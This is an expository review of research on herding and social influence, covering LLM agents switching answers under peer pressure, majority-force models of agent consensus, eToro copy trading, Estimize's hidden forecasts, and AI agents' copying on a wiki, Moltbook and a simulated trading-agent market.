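With factual questions, researchers can check whether following others leads to mistakes. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, tested this mainly with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each option in a multiple-choice question, told it what another agent had answered, and asked again. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the other agent had picked the model's second choice, and 29% of the time when the other agent had picked the option the model considered least likely.

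The model switched most often when it had little confidence in its own answer and found the peer's answer plausible. When the peer gave the model's second choice, the model switched on 9% of questions in a school science test and on 69% in a survey of opinions from around the world. It also deferred slightly more to a peer with a graduate degree than to one with a high school diploma.

How the researchers presented the peers' answers also affected whether the model switched. When they gave the number or percentage of peers behind each answer, the model tended to switch only if more peers disagreed with it than agreed. When they listed each peer's answer separately, the balance of opinion had less effect. Putting the disagreeing peers first led to more switching, although the information was the same. On factual questions, adding the peers' reasons raised the switching rate from about 22%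 to 30%.

Cho and colleagues then formed groups of five agents and gave them difficult factual questions. They counted a group as correct only if all five agents gave the right answer. Dividing the rate of correct groups by the rate of unanimous groups therefore shows how often unanimous answers were right.

| What the agents did | All five agreed | All five agreed and were right | Unanimous answers that were right |
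|---|---|---|---|
| Answered alone | 13% | 4% | about 30% |
| Answered alone, after reasoning step by step | 28% | 23% | 82% |
| Revised after seeing peers' answers, in a random format | 56% | 18% | 32% |
| Revised after seeing graduates' answers with reasons, disagreement first | 54% | 29% | 54% |

When agents saw other agents' answers in a random format, all five agreed four times as often, but their unanimous answers were barely more reliable and were wrong two times in three. The groups did better in the last condition, possibly because reasons convey some of the evidence behind an answer. However, that condition also changed the order of the answers and the peers' stated education, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasons.

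### Agreement in large groups

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options that differed only in popularity. Each agent started with one of the options. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it every other agent's current option and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not instructed to agree.

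Let m be the difference between the two options' shares, so that m is 0 for an even split, 0.2 for a 60–40 split and 1 for full agreement on the first option. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option approximately followed

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how closely a model follows the majority. If 60% of the group holds the first option, an agent with β = 1 chooses it about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the majority. An agent with β = 3 chooses it 77% of the time, so the majority grows. A group needs a β above 1 to develop a lasting majority. To reach full agreement quickly, it needs roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

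For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each had a size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still agree at 1,000, the largest size tested. ScienceAlert noted when the study appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 that the agents had no correct answer to find and that none had information the others lacked. Following the majority was therefore harmless in this experiment, and would be useful if the agents needed a common convention.

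More capable models followed the majority more closely here, but in the music experiment they stayed closer to the choices they made independently. This may be because popularity was the only useful information about the meaningless options, and more capable models read it more accurately, while with songs they could also use the lyrics. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

### Groups that settle on the option they like less

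De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave the agents options they might have views on. They tested nine models on 100 pairs, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", or "cats" and "dogs". A second number, h, now represents the model's own preference:

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

A positive h favours the first option, even when the group is evenly split. But if β is large enough and h is small enough, a group that starts with a big majority for the second option can stay there. This can happen when β exceeds 1 and the size of h is below

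h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With β = 2, the limit h_c is 0.27. A group can therefore get stuck on its less preferred option if its agents would choose the other one up to 74% of the time when evenly split. With β = 3, it can get stuck even if that figure is as high as 93%. This is van de Rijt's condition in another form, because in both cases the less preferred option lasts only if each new choice favours it at least as strongly as the existing majority does.

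The condition held for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, about 60% with a small Gemini model and 30% with GPT-5 mini. When the researchers started groups with a large majority for the less preferred option, the formula correctly distinguished most of the groups that stayed with that option from those that switched to the preferred one.

A temporary intervention can have a lasting effect. In one test, 50 Gemma agents favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The researchers added 35 agents that always supported the second option, and the original 50 switched to it. They did not switch back after the 35 were removed. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, where the model's preference was stronger, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. For some other pairs, agents with a fixed choice could tip the group even when they made up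 less than 10% of it.

The word "misalignment" in the paper's title is stronger than the evidence. De Marzo and colleagues use it for any group that ends up opposite to where it would have gone from an even split, including one that settles on dogs when it would otherwise have chosen cats. The agents also saw only a list of opinions, with no arguments and no record of their own earlier choice. The researchers turned off or minimized reasoning in the models that offered it, and reasoning models were more resistant in the music experiment. The results show that a group can become trapped in a choice it would not otherwise have made, but agents that reason about a practical question may be harder to trap.

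### Predicting a cascade from one agent

Measuring how an agent responds to its peers may make it possible to predict a cascade. In November 2026, Baumann and Starnini tried this with Mistral 7B, a small open model, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share one of four political posts. Each agent saw how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, and decided again whenever that number rose.

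The researchers first tested the model outside the network. For each post, they asked it 200 times whether it would share when m of its k contacts had done so, which gave a probability f(m, k). Since an agent can decide several times, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

An agent with a 10% chance of sharing a post at each of five decisions, for example, has a 41% chance of sharing it at least once. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a standard theory of how cascades spread on networks. The theory closely predicted the final number of sharers and the tipping point, which is the fraction of agents who must share the post at the start for it to reach at least half the network. In a network where a few agents had a very large number of contacts, the tipping point ranged from about 6%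 to 15%, depending on the post.

The predictions worked only when they took account of how many contacts each agent had. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it. When 20 of 100 contacts had, the same fraction, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time. A simpler prediction, based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared a post, was wrong for all four posts in the network with highly connected agents, where it predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade. It also failed to predict a large cascade in a sparse network.

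The simulated agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the researchers had measured everything that could affect a decision. This makes the success of the full method less surprising. Deployed agents have histories, instructions and private documents, and measuring their responses would take many more tests.

### Why the two kinds of experiment disagree

For people, the two kinds of experiment agree fairly well. Van de Rijt also reanalysed an urn game with groups of 20 or 40 players. The next guesses were wrong 77% of the time when about 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, and 57% of the time when 64% were. In both the urn game and the Music Lab, people copied each other too weakly to sustain a mistake.

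Language models almost never joined the crowd against their own signals in Hansen and Lee's market game, but most of them herded more than people did in the music experiment. Price cannot be the main reason they didn't herd in the market game. Popular shares are more expensive to buy, which has no equivalent when recommending songs, but the models didn't herd when the share price was fixed either.

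A more likely reason is the kind of evidence the models had. In the market game, they could convert the stated accuracy of their signals into a value and compare it with the price. An agent choosing between song titles has no such number. The switching rates that Cho and colleagues measured support this explanation indirectly. A model deferred most when it was least sure of its own answer, but the study compared different questions and did not vary the stated reliability of the evidence.

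The form of the social information probably matters too. A count of recommendations is as easy to use as the advisers' verdicts that swayed models in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, whereas the market game showed only a list of trades.

Finally, the music worlds had 720 agents, while the market game had eight periods. Feedback over hundreds of choices can turn a slight preference for popular songs into a large difference between worlds, but it cannot create that preference, and a longer version of the market game produced little herding. The two experiments also measured different things. An agent that gives popularity a little weight might follow its own signal in every round of a short game, yet thousands of such choices could add up to a large divergence between worlds.

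How much each of these differences contributes is conjecture, because none of the experiments varied them one at a time and no model took part in both the market game and the music experiment. A direct test would put the same models in an urn game with hundreds of players, show them a running count of earlier guesses, and vary whether they know how reliable their own signals are.

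## Evidence from social trading platforms

In the experiments with songs and opinions, agents and people often had little information beyond a popularity count. Social trading platforms show that count next to each person's past results, and users copy each other's trades with real money. If people followed crowds only because they lacked better information, they should follow them much less on these platforms.

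### How copying works on eToro

Most of the evidence comes from eToro, an online broker for private investors. Researchers have most closely studied the years between 2010 and 2013, when its users traded mainly currencies and could borrow to take positions worth up to 400 times their own stake. *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (Krafft, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average stake was about $30, which borrowing turned into about $4,000 of buying power.

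Users could sort the site's list of traders by number of copiers or by measures of performance, such as the percentage of profitable weeks. Each trader's profile showed her returns and number of copiers over time. Another page showed trades as people made them.

eToro users could imitate each other in two ways. A copy trade duplicated a single trade by another user. With mirror trades, a user set aside money to follow a trader, and eToro automatically repeated all that trader's future trades in proportion to the sum until the user stopped. A user could mirror up to 20 traders and give each at most 40% of their funds. If a thousand users mirrored the same trader, that trader's decision to sell euros would produce 1,001 sales based on one person's opinion.

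Copiers on eToro concentrate on very few traders. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports, using public data from May 2018, that little more than 1% of the 193,701 traders in the platform's rankings had any copiers. Among those who did, the top 5% had 92.8% of all copying relationships. eToro also paid popular traders, in some cases up to 2% a year of the money invested in copying them, so they had a reason to seek copiers.

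### Profitable mirroring in the early years

*Decoding Social Influence and the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Pan, Altshuler and Pentland, 2012) analysed 5.8 million eToro trades from August 2010 to January 2012. About 3 million were independent trades, 2.7 million were mirror trades and about 100,000 were copy trades. The average trade lost 2.8%, and only 16% of users made a profit. In trades between euros and dollars, which made up over 82% of transactions, mirror trades made a small profit on average and did better than independent trades.

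To test how well the crowd chose its leaders, they compared what an investor would have earned by following each day's most-mirrored traders with the earnings from following the traders who had the highest returns so far. With the top five or ten traders, both strategies were about equally profitable. With the top 50, only the strategy based on returns had a clearly positive result, and with the top 100 neither did. Among the 300 most-followed traders, rank had no visible relation to returns except at the very top. Similarly, in Salganik and colleagues' earlier Music Lab experiment, the best songs usually did well and chance decided much of the rest.

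Follower counts were also far more unequal than returns. About 70% fewer traders reached each additional unit of accumulated return, so extreme returns were very rare. The number of traders fell much more slowly as follower counts rose, shrinking by a fixed proportion only each time the count doubled. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that users followed people because others already did. The inequality alone doesn't prove this, since users who judged performance independently would also all want to follow the best trader. The lack of a relation between rank and returns is better evidence.

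### Copy trades and the 60% majority

Pan and colleagues also calculated the share of each day's trades that were purchases. The variance of this share was five times as high for copy trades (0.03) as for independent trades (0.006). For n independent decisions, each equally likely to be a purchase or a sale, the variance would be 0.25/n. The share for copy trades therefore varied about as much as it would with eight independent decisions a day, although users made several hundred copy trades on a typical day.

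When independent traders leaned one way, copiers tended to lean the same way more strongly. Pan and colleagues fitted a line to the two daily shares and got a slope of 1.37. They illustrate it with a case in which 60% of individuals decide to sell, and exposure to others' trades raises that share to 80%. The 80% figure is too high. Multiplying 60% by 1.37 gives 82%, but the same calculation would turn the 40% who buy into 55%, so the two shares would add up to 137%.

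The paper's own model avoids this problem. It assumes that a user who would buy with probability p consults one other user, and becomes more likely to buy by an amount a if that user is buying, or less likely by the same amount if that user is selling. The new probability is

(p + a)p + (p − a)(1 − p) = (1 + 2a)p − a.

A slope of 1.37 implies that a is 0.185, and a 60% majority then becomes 64%.

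This amplification also explains less than half of the extra volatility. The correlation between the two daily shares was 0.62, so independent traders' leanings account for about 38% of the variance in copy trades. Much of the rest may have come from many users copying the same few trades on a given day.

Copiers' timing was poor too. When they bought heavily, the euro tended to be below its recent average the next day (correlation −0.35, though statistically weak), while independent trades showed no such relation. Pan and colleagues conclude that social influence contributes to market overreaction. But as Krafft and colleagues observe, eToro's users traded small sums in a market worth trillions of dollars a day, so they can hardly have moved the price. The correlation may instead reflect copiers joining trends late.

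### Mirroring that lost money

Joseph, Riedl and colleagues (2025), in *When Influence Misleads*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. Both papers use data from the same company, and Pentland co-wrote both. The later one covers 164,634 traders between 10 April and 16 October 2013, when the number of people mirroring others had levelled off. The table gives average returns in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

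| Traders and trades | Average return |
|---|---|
| Traders who never mirrored | +1.2 |
| Traders who mirrored, all trades | −11.0 |
| Traders who mirrored, their own trades only | −6.9 |
| Traders who mirrored, mirrored trades only | −61.2 |

People who mirror others may be worse traders to begin with, so the most informative rows are the last two, which cover the same people. They lost about nine times as much on mirrored trades as on their own.

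Joseph and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each trader's popularity and her return over the previous 30 days. It averaged only 0.11. Popularity changed slowly, while returns were erratic and past returns did not predict future ones. In a group this large, luck alone produces impressive records. If all 164,634 traders had an even chance of making a profit each month, about 40 of them would do so twelve months in a row.

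The researchers compared traders whom users began to mirror with traders whom they did not, to see which signal users relied on. A regression gave coefficients of 15.68 for popularity and 0.34 for recent performance. The coefficients depend on how the researchers scaled the two variables, and they report only that they normalised both, so the 46-fold ratio doesn't show how a user would weigh ten more followers against a slightly higher return. If they divided each variable by its standard deviation, one unit of popularity is a very large step for most traders, because a few people with huge followings inflate the standard deviation. If they fitted each variable to a range from 0 to 1, one unit of popularity is the whole gap between the least and the most popular trader.

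The comparison group may also exaggerate the effect. Most traders on eToro have no copiers, so the traders a user did not choose will usually have none, while those near the top of a sorted list may have many. Some of the apparent preference for popular traders may therefore exist because they were easier to find.

### Changing leaders, and a simulated redesign

Users mirrored an average of 2.3 traders at a time, and some replaced them much more often than others. Those who switched more often had modestly better returns, by roughly 2 to 5 basis points for a tenfold increase in the replacement rate, depending on which type of logarithm the fit used. Better choices of whom to follow can't easily explain the difference, because past returns did not predict future ones. People who switched traders often may just have been more attentive or experienced, which would have improved their own trades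 too.

Joseph and colleagues then simulated a platform in which they could vary each signal's influence. Cutting the weight of popularity relative to performance by 10% raised overall returns by 6.6%. Frequent revision helped a great deal when users considered only performance, but made no difference when they considered only popularity.

The simulation favours this result by assuming that its traders' independent returns persist for a short time, so someone who did well yesterday tends to do well today. In the real data, 30-day returns persisted about as much as they did in randomly shuffled data, so ranking real traders by recent performance might achieve much less.

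### Why the two studies disagree

Pan and colleagues averaged over trades, while Joseph and colleagues averaged over users, counting each person once. If a few users mirrored good traders thousands of times and most users mirrored bad traders a handful of times, the average per trade could be positive and the average per user negative.

The studies also appear to define returns differently. Joseph and colleagues divide profit by the full value of the position, including borrowed money, whereas Pan and colleagues seem to divide it by the user's own stake. This difference can change the sign of the average return. Suppose one trade gains 1% on a position worth 100 times the stake, and another loses 2% on a position worth ten times the stake. The average return is a 0.5% loss when measured against the positions but a 40% gain when measured against the stakes.

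The market may have changed too. Pan and colleagues studied one pair of currencies during roughly the first year of mirroring, when leaders and followers may have been unusual. Apesteguia and colleagues summarise a 2014 analysis of eToro by Liu and others, which found that copied trades were more likely than ordinary ones to make a profit but tended to lose more when they failed. The average return on copied trades would therefore depend heavily on how many large losses fell within the period studied.

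Joseph and colleagues' result is more useful for someone deciding whether to mirror other people's trades, because it compares the same people's mirrored and independent trades on a mature platform. Applying one method to both periods would show how much of the disagreement between the results is not due to differences in method.

### Popularity as a shared memory

Krafft and colleagues take a more favourable view of the crowd. They analysed a year of trading by 57,455 eToro users and argue that popularity can act as a summary of past evidence, which saves each user from having to study it. In their model, a user first picks a trader to consider, with a probability proportional to that trader's number of followers. The user then checks the trader's recent performance. If it is good, she follows the trader with probability η, which is above one half, and if it is bad, with probability 1 −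 η. Otherwise she starts again. The chance that she ends up following trader j is

pⱼLⱼ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … ),

where p is a trader's number of followers and L is either η or 1 − η. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, with popularity as the prior belief and recent performance as the new evidence.

Suppose trader A has 900 followers, trader B has 100, and η is 0.6. If A has just done badly and B well, the odds that a new user follows A rather than B are 900 × 0.4 to 100 × 0.6, or 6 to 1, down from 9 to 1. If everyone chooses again each day while A keeps doing badly and B keeps doing well, B overtakes A on the sixth day. Users don't have to remember earlier results, because the follower counts already reflect them. Krafft and colleagues prove that a large group of such users approximates Bayesian inference, even though each user does very little work.

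The model fitted the data better than five alternatives. Traders gained more copiers after doing well, and the gain was larger for those who were already popular, as the formula predicts. *Popularity and Performance* (Krafft, Zheng and colleagues, 2014) had reported the same pattern in an earlier sample of 24,587 users. The pattern held even without the 100 most popular traders, who may have gained copiers just by appearing at the top of the list.

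Such a group avoids the cascades of the classic model for two reasons. Performance is public, so users who follow the crowd do not hide private evidence. Users also choose traders at random, with probabilities proportional to their beliefs, so less popular traders keep getting some followers and can recover. In simulations, the group did best when a trader's chance of being considered was exactly proportional to her popularity. Relying on popularity even slightly more or less made the results much worse.

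The argument that users benefit relies on the proof and the simulations, not on users' actual returns. Both assume that one option is better than the rest and stays better. If trading returns are mostly luck, follower counts mostly reflect past luck, and there is little for the group to learn. Krafft and colleagues could therefore be right about how people use popularity even if Joseph and colleagues are right that it is of little use on eToro. Users may also have become less discerning over time, since a model based on popularity alone predicted their choices relatively better in the second year of data than in the first.

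### When a few traders dominate

*Prediction & Prevention of Disproportionally Dominant Agents* (Lera, Pentland and Sornette, 2017) examines when a network like eToro comes to depend on a few people. In its model, a trader attracts new followers in proportion to her number of existing followers multiplied by her "fitness". The paper measures fitness as the number of new followers she gains for each one she already has, so it reflects appeal and not necessarily skill.

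The distribution of fitness determines which of two regimes the network enters as it grows. In one, fitter traders gain more followers, but every trader's share of the total shrinks towards zero. In the other, called "winner-takes-all", at least one trader keeps a fixed share however large the network becomes. This happens when most traders have low fitness and a few have high fitness. A group in this regime would fail Golub and Jackson's condition for an accurate consensus.

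Lera and colleagues estimate that eToro entered the winner-takes-all regime in early May 2013 and left it in late June without anyone intervening. They suggest that traders who looked unusually fit had been lucky, and that their luck ran out. Profits per trade became more widely spread after the platform entered the regime. Less varied trading would produce this effect, but a more volatile market could have done so too. Joseph and colleagues' sample includes these weeks, so their averages partly describe an unusually concentrated platform.

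The model also implies that restricting the top traders helps only briefly, because others soon replace them. Helping less popular traders attract followers would have a more lasting effect, because it changes the conditions that allow someone to dominate.

### Copying the luckiest risk-taker

On a real platform, it is hard to tell whether users are copying skill or luck. Apesteguia and colleagues ran a laboratory market in which earnings depended mostly on luck and on how much risk people took. They asked 176 students to choose one of four assets and decide when to sell it. The safest asset's price never changed, while the riskiest usually rose by 10% or fell by 3% in each period. The riskiest also had a 4% chance in each period of crashing to half its starting price and staying there, which made the chance of a crash 80% over all 40 periods.

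Each student chose an asset twice. Before the second choice, 48 students saw a ranking of 80 others by their first-round earnings. Another 48 saw the ranking and could also click to copy someone on it, which gave them whatever that person earned in the second round. The 80 ranked students made their second choice without this information, and 32% of them chose the riskiest asset, compared with 48% of students who only saw the ranking. Among those who could also copy, 65% either chose the riskiest asset or copied someone who had chosen it in the first round.

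Of the 48 students who could copy others, 17 did, and 12 of those picked the top earner. A separate test of attitudes to risk had suggested that only one of the 48 would want the riskiest asset. The more cautious students were, if anything, more likely to copy, perhaps because they did not realise how much risk the top earners had taken.

The copiers did well because the top earner unexpectedly switched to a safer asset and made a good return. That was luck too, and in the version published in 2020, Apesteguia and colleagues still conclude that copy trading leads to excessive risk taking. Their experiment shows a weakness in Joseph and colleagues' proposal to emphasise performance. Traders who top a ranking by returns have often taken large risks and been lucky, so a platform would need to adjust returns for risk as well as make popularity less prominent.

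### Hiding other people's forecasts

Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of companies' earnings, stopped its users from seeing each other's forecasts. Unlike the choice of which trader to copy, each forecast can be checked within months against the company's reported earnings.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, analysed 38,115 forecasts by 2,516 users, a third of whom were financial professionals. The site's logs recorded whether each user had looked at the existing forecasts first. Users who looked were up to 0.7 cents per share more accurate. But the group's average forecast was about 3.8 cents less accurate when everyone had looked than when nobody had, a large difference given a typical error of three cents.

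A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a company will earn 100 cents per share, and two users independently forecast 96 and 106. Their average is 101, an error of one cent. If the second user sees the first forecast and moves halfway towards it, she forecasts 101 and cuts her own error from six cents to one. The average drops to 98.5, and its error rises to 1.5 cents. In general,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − diversity,

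where diversity is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. In the example, the average squared error falls from 26 to 8.5, but diversity falls further, from 25 to 6.25.

Users did not defer very much, even after looking at others' forecasts. Da and Huang's regression implies that those who had not looked gave their own information about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their forecasts most accurate. For those who had looked, the figure was 1.2. Overweighting one's own information helps the group, much as overconfidence does in a cascade. The most influential users were no more accurate than the rest.

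People may look at others' forecasts mainly when they know little themselves, so Da and Huang ran a randomised experiment with Estimize in 2015. The site hid existing forecasts from randomly chosen users and for randomly chosen companies. The researchers matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the others. In a draft of the paper, Da and Huang (2015) report that the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. They put the probability of such a result by chance below 0.0001, but a simple binomial test gives about 0.02, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming. In a pilot with 13 companies, users could revise their blind forecasts after seeing the others. The original average was clearly better than the revised one in ten cases and clearly worse in two.

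Estimize began hiding forecasts from all users in November 2015, and its averages became more accurate over the following year. According to the Mendoza School of Business, where Da works, Estimize's average beat that of Wall Street analysts 64% of the time when users could not see each other's forecasts, and 57% of the time when they could. It is unclear whether these figures come from the randomised experiment or from a comparison in which other things also differed.

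### From human traders to AI agents

The findings about how mirroring works should apply almost unchanged to AI agents. In a mirror trade, software already repeats someone else's order, and the result is the same whether a person or an agent set it up. The problem of lucky records also carries over, because it comes from choosing among many noisy histories, not from human psychology. A marketplace that ranks thousands of trading agents by last month's return will put some at the top that took risks and got lucky.

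Findings about how people choose whom to copy are a weaker guide to how agents would choose. An eToro user with $30 at stake had little reason to look beyond the first screen of a list, whereas an agent could download every trader's history, adjust it for risk and test whether it was better than chance. It is unclear whether agents would do this without instructions. In Hashemi and colleagues' music experiment, most models relied on popularity more than people did, although the models had no performance figures to consult. Finding out whether agents would analyze performance or follow popularity requires observing agents that trade and choose sources in practice.

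Krafft and colleagues' favourable case may be harder to reproduce with AI, because it depends on users spreading their choices in proportion to the evidence. If copies of one model all selected the highest-scoring trader, the other traders would have no followers, and the group could no longer correct a mistake.

Agents could also change leaders far more often than people do, as Joseph and colleagues' results might seem to recommend, but if they all used the same performance score, they would all switch to the same trader at once. Any harm from this would not show up in the simulated redesign, where each follower earns the leader's full return however many others follow, or in the eToro data, where the users' trades were too small to affect exchange rates.

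Hiding the forecasts at Estimize helped because students, analysts and people who worked in the relevant industries knew different things about a company, and hiding the forecasts kept that knowledge in the average. Agents that run on one model and read the same filings have fewer such differences, so hiding their answers from each other would probably help less.

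## AI agents observed outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns agents their private signals, so it is much harder to tell why they act alike. If ten trading agents buy shares in the same chipmaker one morning, an observer cannot tell from their positions whether they copied each other, read the same news or run on the same model. Economists call this the reflection problem, after a 1993 paper by Charles Manski.

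Solving this problem requires information beyond the agents' positions, such as what each agent could see before it acted, how similar agents behave when they cannot see each other, or which agents saw a message by chance.

### A wiki that preserved what agents could see

In June 2026, thousands of short-lived AI agents taking timed tests left notes for one another on a small public wiki. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames. A typical username was active for two hours. The agents remembered nothing afterwards, so habits could pass to later agents only through the wiki's pages.

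An agent could find other agents' notes only on the page it was editing and in a list of the latest edits. The wiki saved every version of every page, so the researchers could reconstruct both as they stood just before each edit. Such records are rare, as data on people's behaviour usually show what someone did but not what they had seen first. The wiki's records still show only what was available to an agent, not what it read.

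Each agent had to choose a page, a username and its wording. In all three choices, it picked an option with a probability close to that option's share of what it could see. The researchers modeled each choice using agents that copy without judging quality or usefulness.

In the page model, an agent creates a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on the same page. Each edit puts the page back at the top of the list, which makes the next agent more likely to pick it. This is enough to concentrate agents on a few pages. In the model, 2.8% of pages attract at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the wiki.

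A page's visibility on the list mattered more than its popularity. Among pages with a similar number of past authors, a page that filled ten lines of the list was eight times as likely to attract an agent as a page that filled one. Among equally visible pages, having more past authors made no difference beyond the first few. A page therefore lost its advantage once it dropped off the list, whereas a song in the Music Lab kept its download count.

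The username model builds each name from three pieces, such as "Research" or "Helper". An agent copies each piece from one of the last 30 names 93% of the time and invents it 7% of the time. The model produces 252 different pieces, compared with 256 on the wiki, and uses the most common one 477 times, compared with 432. The researchers chose the 7% to match those two wiki figures, so the better evidence for the model is that it also reproduces how often the other pieces occurred.

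The wording model covers 17 cases in which two forms competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If ρ is the share of form A already on the page, an agent writes A with probability

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where μ_A is the chance of writing A when only B is in view, and μ_B is the reverse. If both are 5% and A has 80% of the page, the next agent writes A 77% of the time. The model reproduces a patchwork in which pages are consistent internally but differ from each other. Two uses on the same page agreed more often than two uses on different pages, by 15 percentage points in the model and 19 on the wiki.

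The two μ values also control self-correction, which pulls a page back towards the form the model writes by default, whether or not that form is better. They add up to 28% on average for capital letters and number formats, but only 9% for terms that agents had coined on the wiki, so an early lead lasts much longer for those terms.

Some of the apparent copying may have other causes. Agents with the same task wrote on the same pages at about the same time, so an agent might put "OECD" in its name because its questions came from the OECD's website. Names such as "Agent" and "Helper" may be ones the model tends to choose anyway. Neither explanation works well for the choice between "R4" and "#4". In 348 cases, most earlier uses on the page took one form while most recent uses elsewhere took the other. Agents used the page's form in 72% of these cases.

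De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first can steer a population of AI agents, including on which answer the agents accept as right. Their evidence comes from choices of pages, names and wording, where no option was wrong. They did not measure how often agents copied a false answer.

### Votes and imitation on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed its first eight months, with 4.2 million posts and about 185,000 active agents. The paper cites a security investigation which found that some 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, so dozens of votes could reflect one person's instructions.

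As on human platforms, a few posts received most of the attention. However, a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit the two grow roughly in proportion.

Upvotes were also a poor guide to a post's content. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that a post's upvotes had a correlation of only 0.06 with its length and 0.32 with its number of comments. The correlation with comments may arise because upvoted posts become more visible and so attract more upvotes and comments.

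Much of what the agents did came from a shared checklist, which they downloaded from the site every 30 minutes. Around 1 March, a new version added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and the number of daily posts fell by 48%. Thousands of agents went quiet together while following the same file, which would look like herding in a record of their activity alone. Another new instruction was to upvote posts and comments they enjoyed. In the four days of data that followed, the share of comments with an upvote rose only slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%.

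Researchers disagree about whether reputation attracts followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's followers and its "karma", the site's reputation score, while Zerhoudi and colleagues report 0.001. In the latter data, the five agents with the most karma had 551,000 points between them and averaged ten posts each. A few accounts like these can bring a correlation close to zero, so the results may differ mainly because the samples included different accounts.

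The evidence on imitation is mixed too. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents' later posts did not become more like their own most upvoted posts, or like posts they had commented on. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and converged on their communities' norms.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, offer an explanation for convergence without copying. In many specialised communities, posts grew more alike over 18 weeks, but those of long-standing members did not. Newcomers already resembled the community they joined, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen community. Agents whose posts fitted in also stayed slightly longer, for 3.7 weeks instead of 3.4. Agents can therefore act alike because similar agents gather in the same place,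 another possibility that position data cannot rule out.

Agents seem to have copied far more on the wiki than on Moltbook, but the studies measured different things. The wiki study compared an agent's writing with text it could see at the time, while most of the Moltbook studies looked for lasting changes in later posts. An agent with little memory could copy the text in front of it without showing any change in its later posts.

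### Two hundred agents in a live market

Neither the wiki nor Moltbook had a comparison group of agents that could not see the others. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included such groups in an experiment with 200 trading agents over seven US trading days in October 2026. Each agent managed its own simulated account of $100,000 at live market prices and tried to beat SPY, a fund that tracks 500 large US companies. The agents' orders could not move prices.

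The agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, with five groups of ten agents for each model. One group was isolated. Three groups used message boards, the first framed as competitive, the second as collaborative, and the third as collaborative with a way to wake a particular colleague. Members of the fifth group could read each other's published notes. For each decision, the platform logged everything from the group that it had shown the agent beforehand.

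The researchers measured the overlap between two accounts by adding up the smaller of the two percentage holdings in each share. If one agent has 30% of its account in share X and 20% in share Y, and another has 10% and 40%, their overlap is 10% + 20% = 30%. The table gives the average overlap between members of each group, excluding SPY.

| Group | DeepSeek | Grok | Opus | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
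| Isolated | 14% | 8% | 18% | 2% |
| Competitive board | 31% | 20% | 31% | 0% |
| Collaborative board | 31% | 36% | 15% | 18% |
| Board with wake-up requests | 34% | 44% | 16% | 1% |
| Shared notes | 40% | 11% | 15% | 1% |

With DeepSeek and Grok, the isolated group had the lowest overlap of the five groups. This is limited evidence, because each model had only one group of each kind. If communication made no difference, the isolated group would still have the lowest overlap for at least two of the four models about 18% of the time. The size of the gaps, especially for DeepSeek, makes chance a less likely explanation.

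The table's Opus results would be misleading without the first row. All 50 Opus agents bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day, and the ten isolated agents did so without seeing anyone else's trades. Someone who saw only the message boards would probably have concluded that the agents copied each other. Similarly, every agent on one Opus board adopted 3.5% as a warning level for the bond market, and three said they had taken it from the board. But nine of the ten agents on the competitive Opus board wrote down the same level, although nobody there had posted it.

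### What a fresh message changed

Chance also determined which agents saw which messages. Each morning the platform started the agents in an order unrelated to their earlier returns or activity. Some pairs started less than a minute apart, so neither agent could see the other's new post, while others started far enough apart that the later agent could almost always see the earlier one's post.

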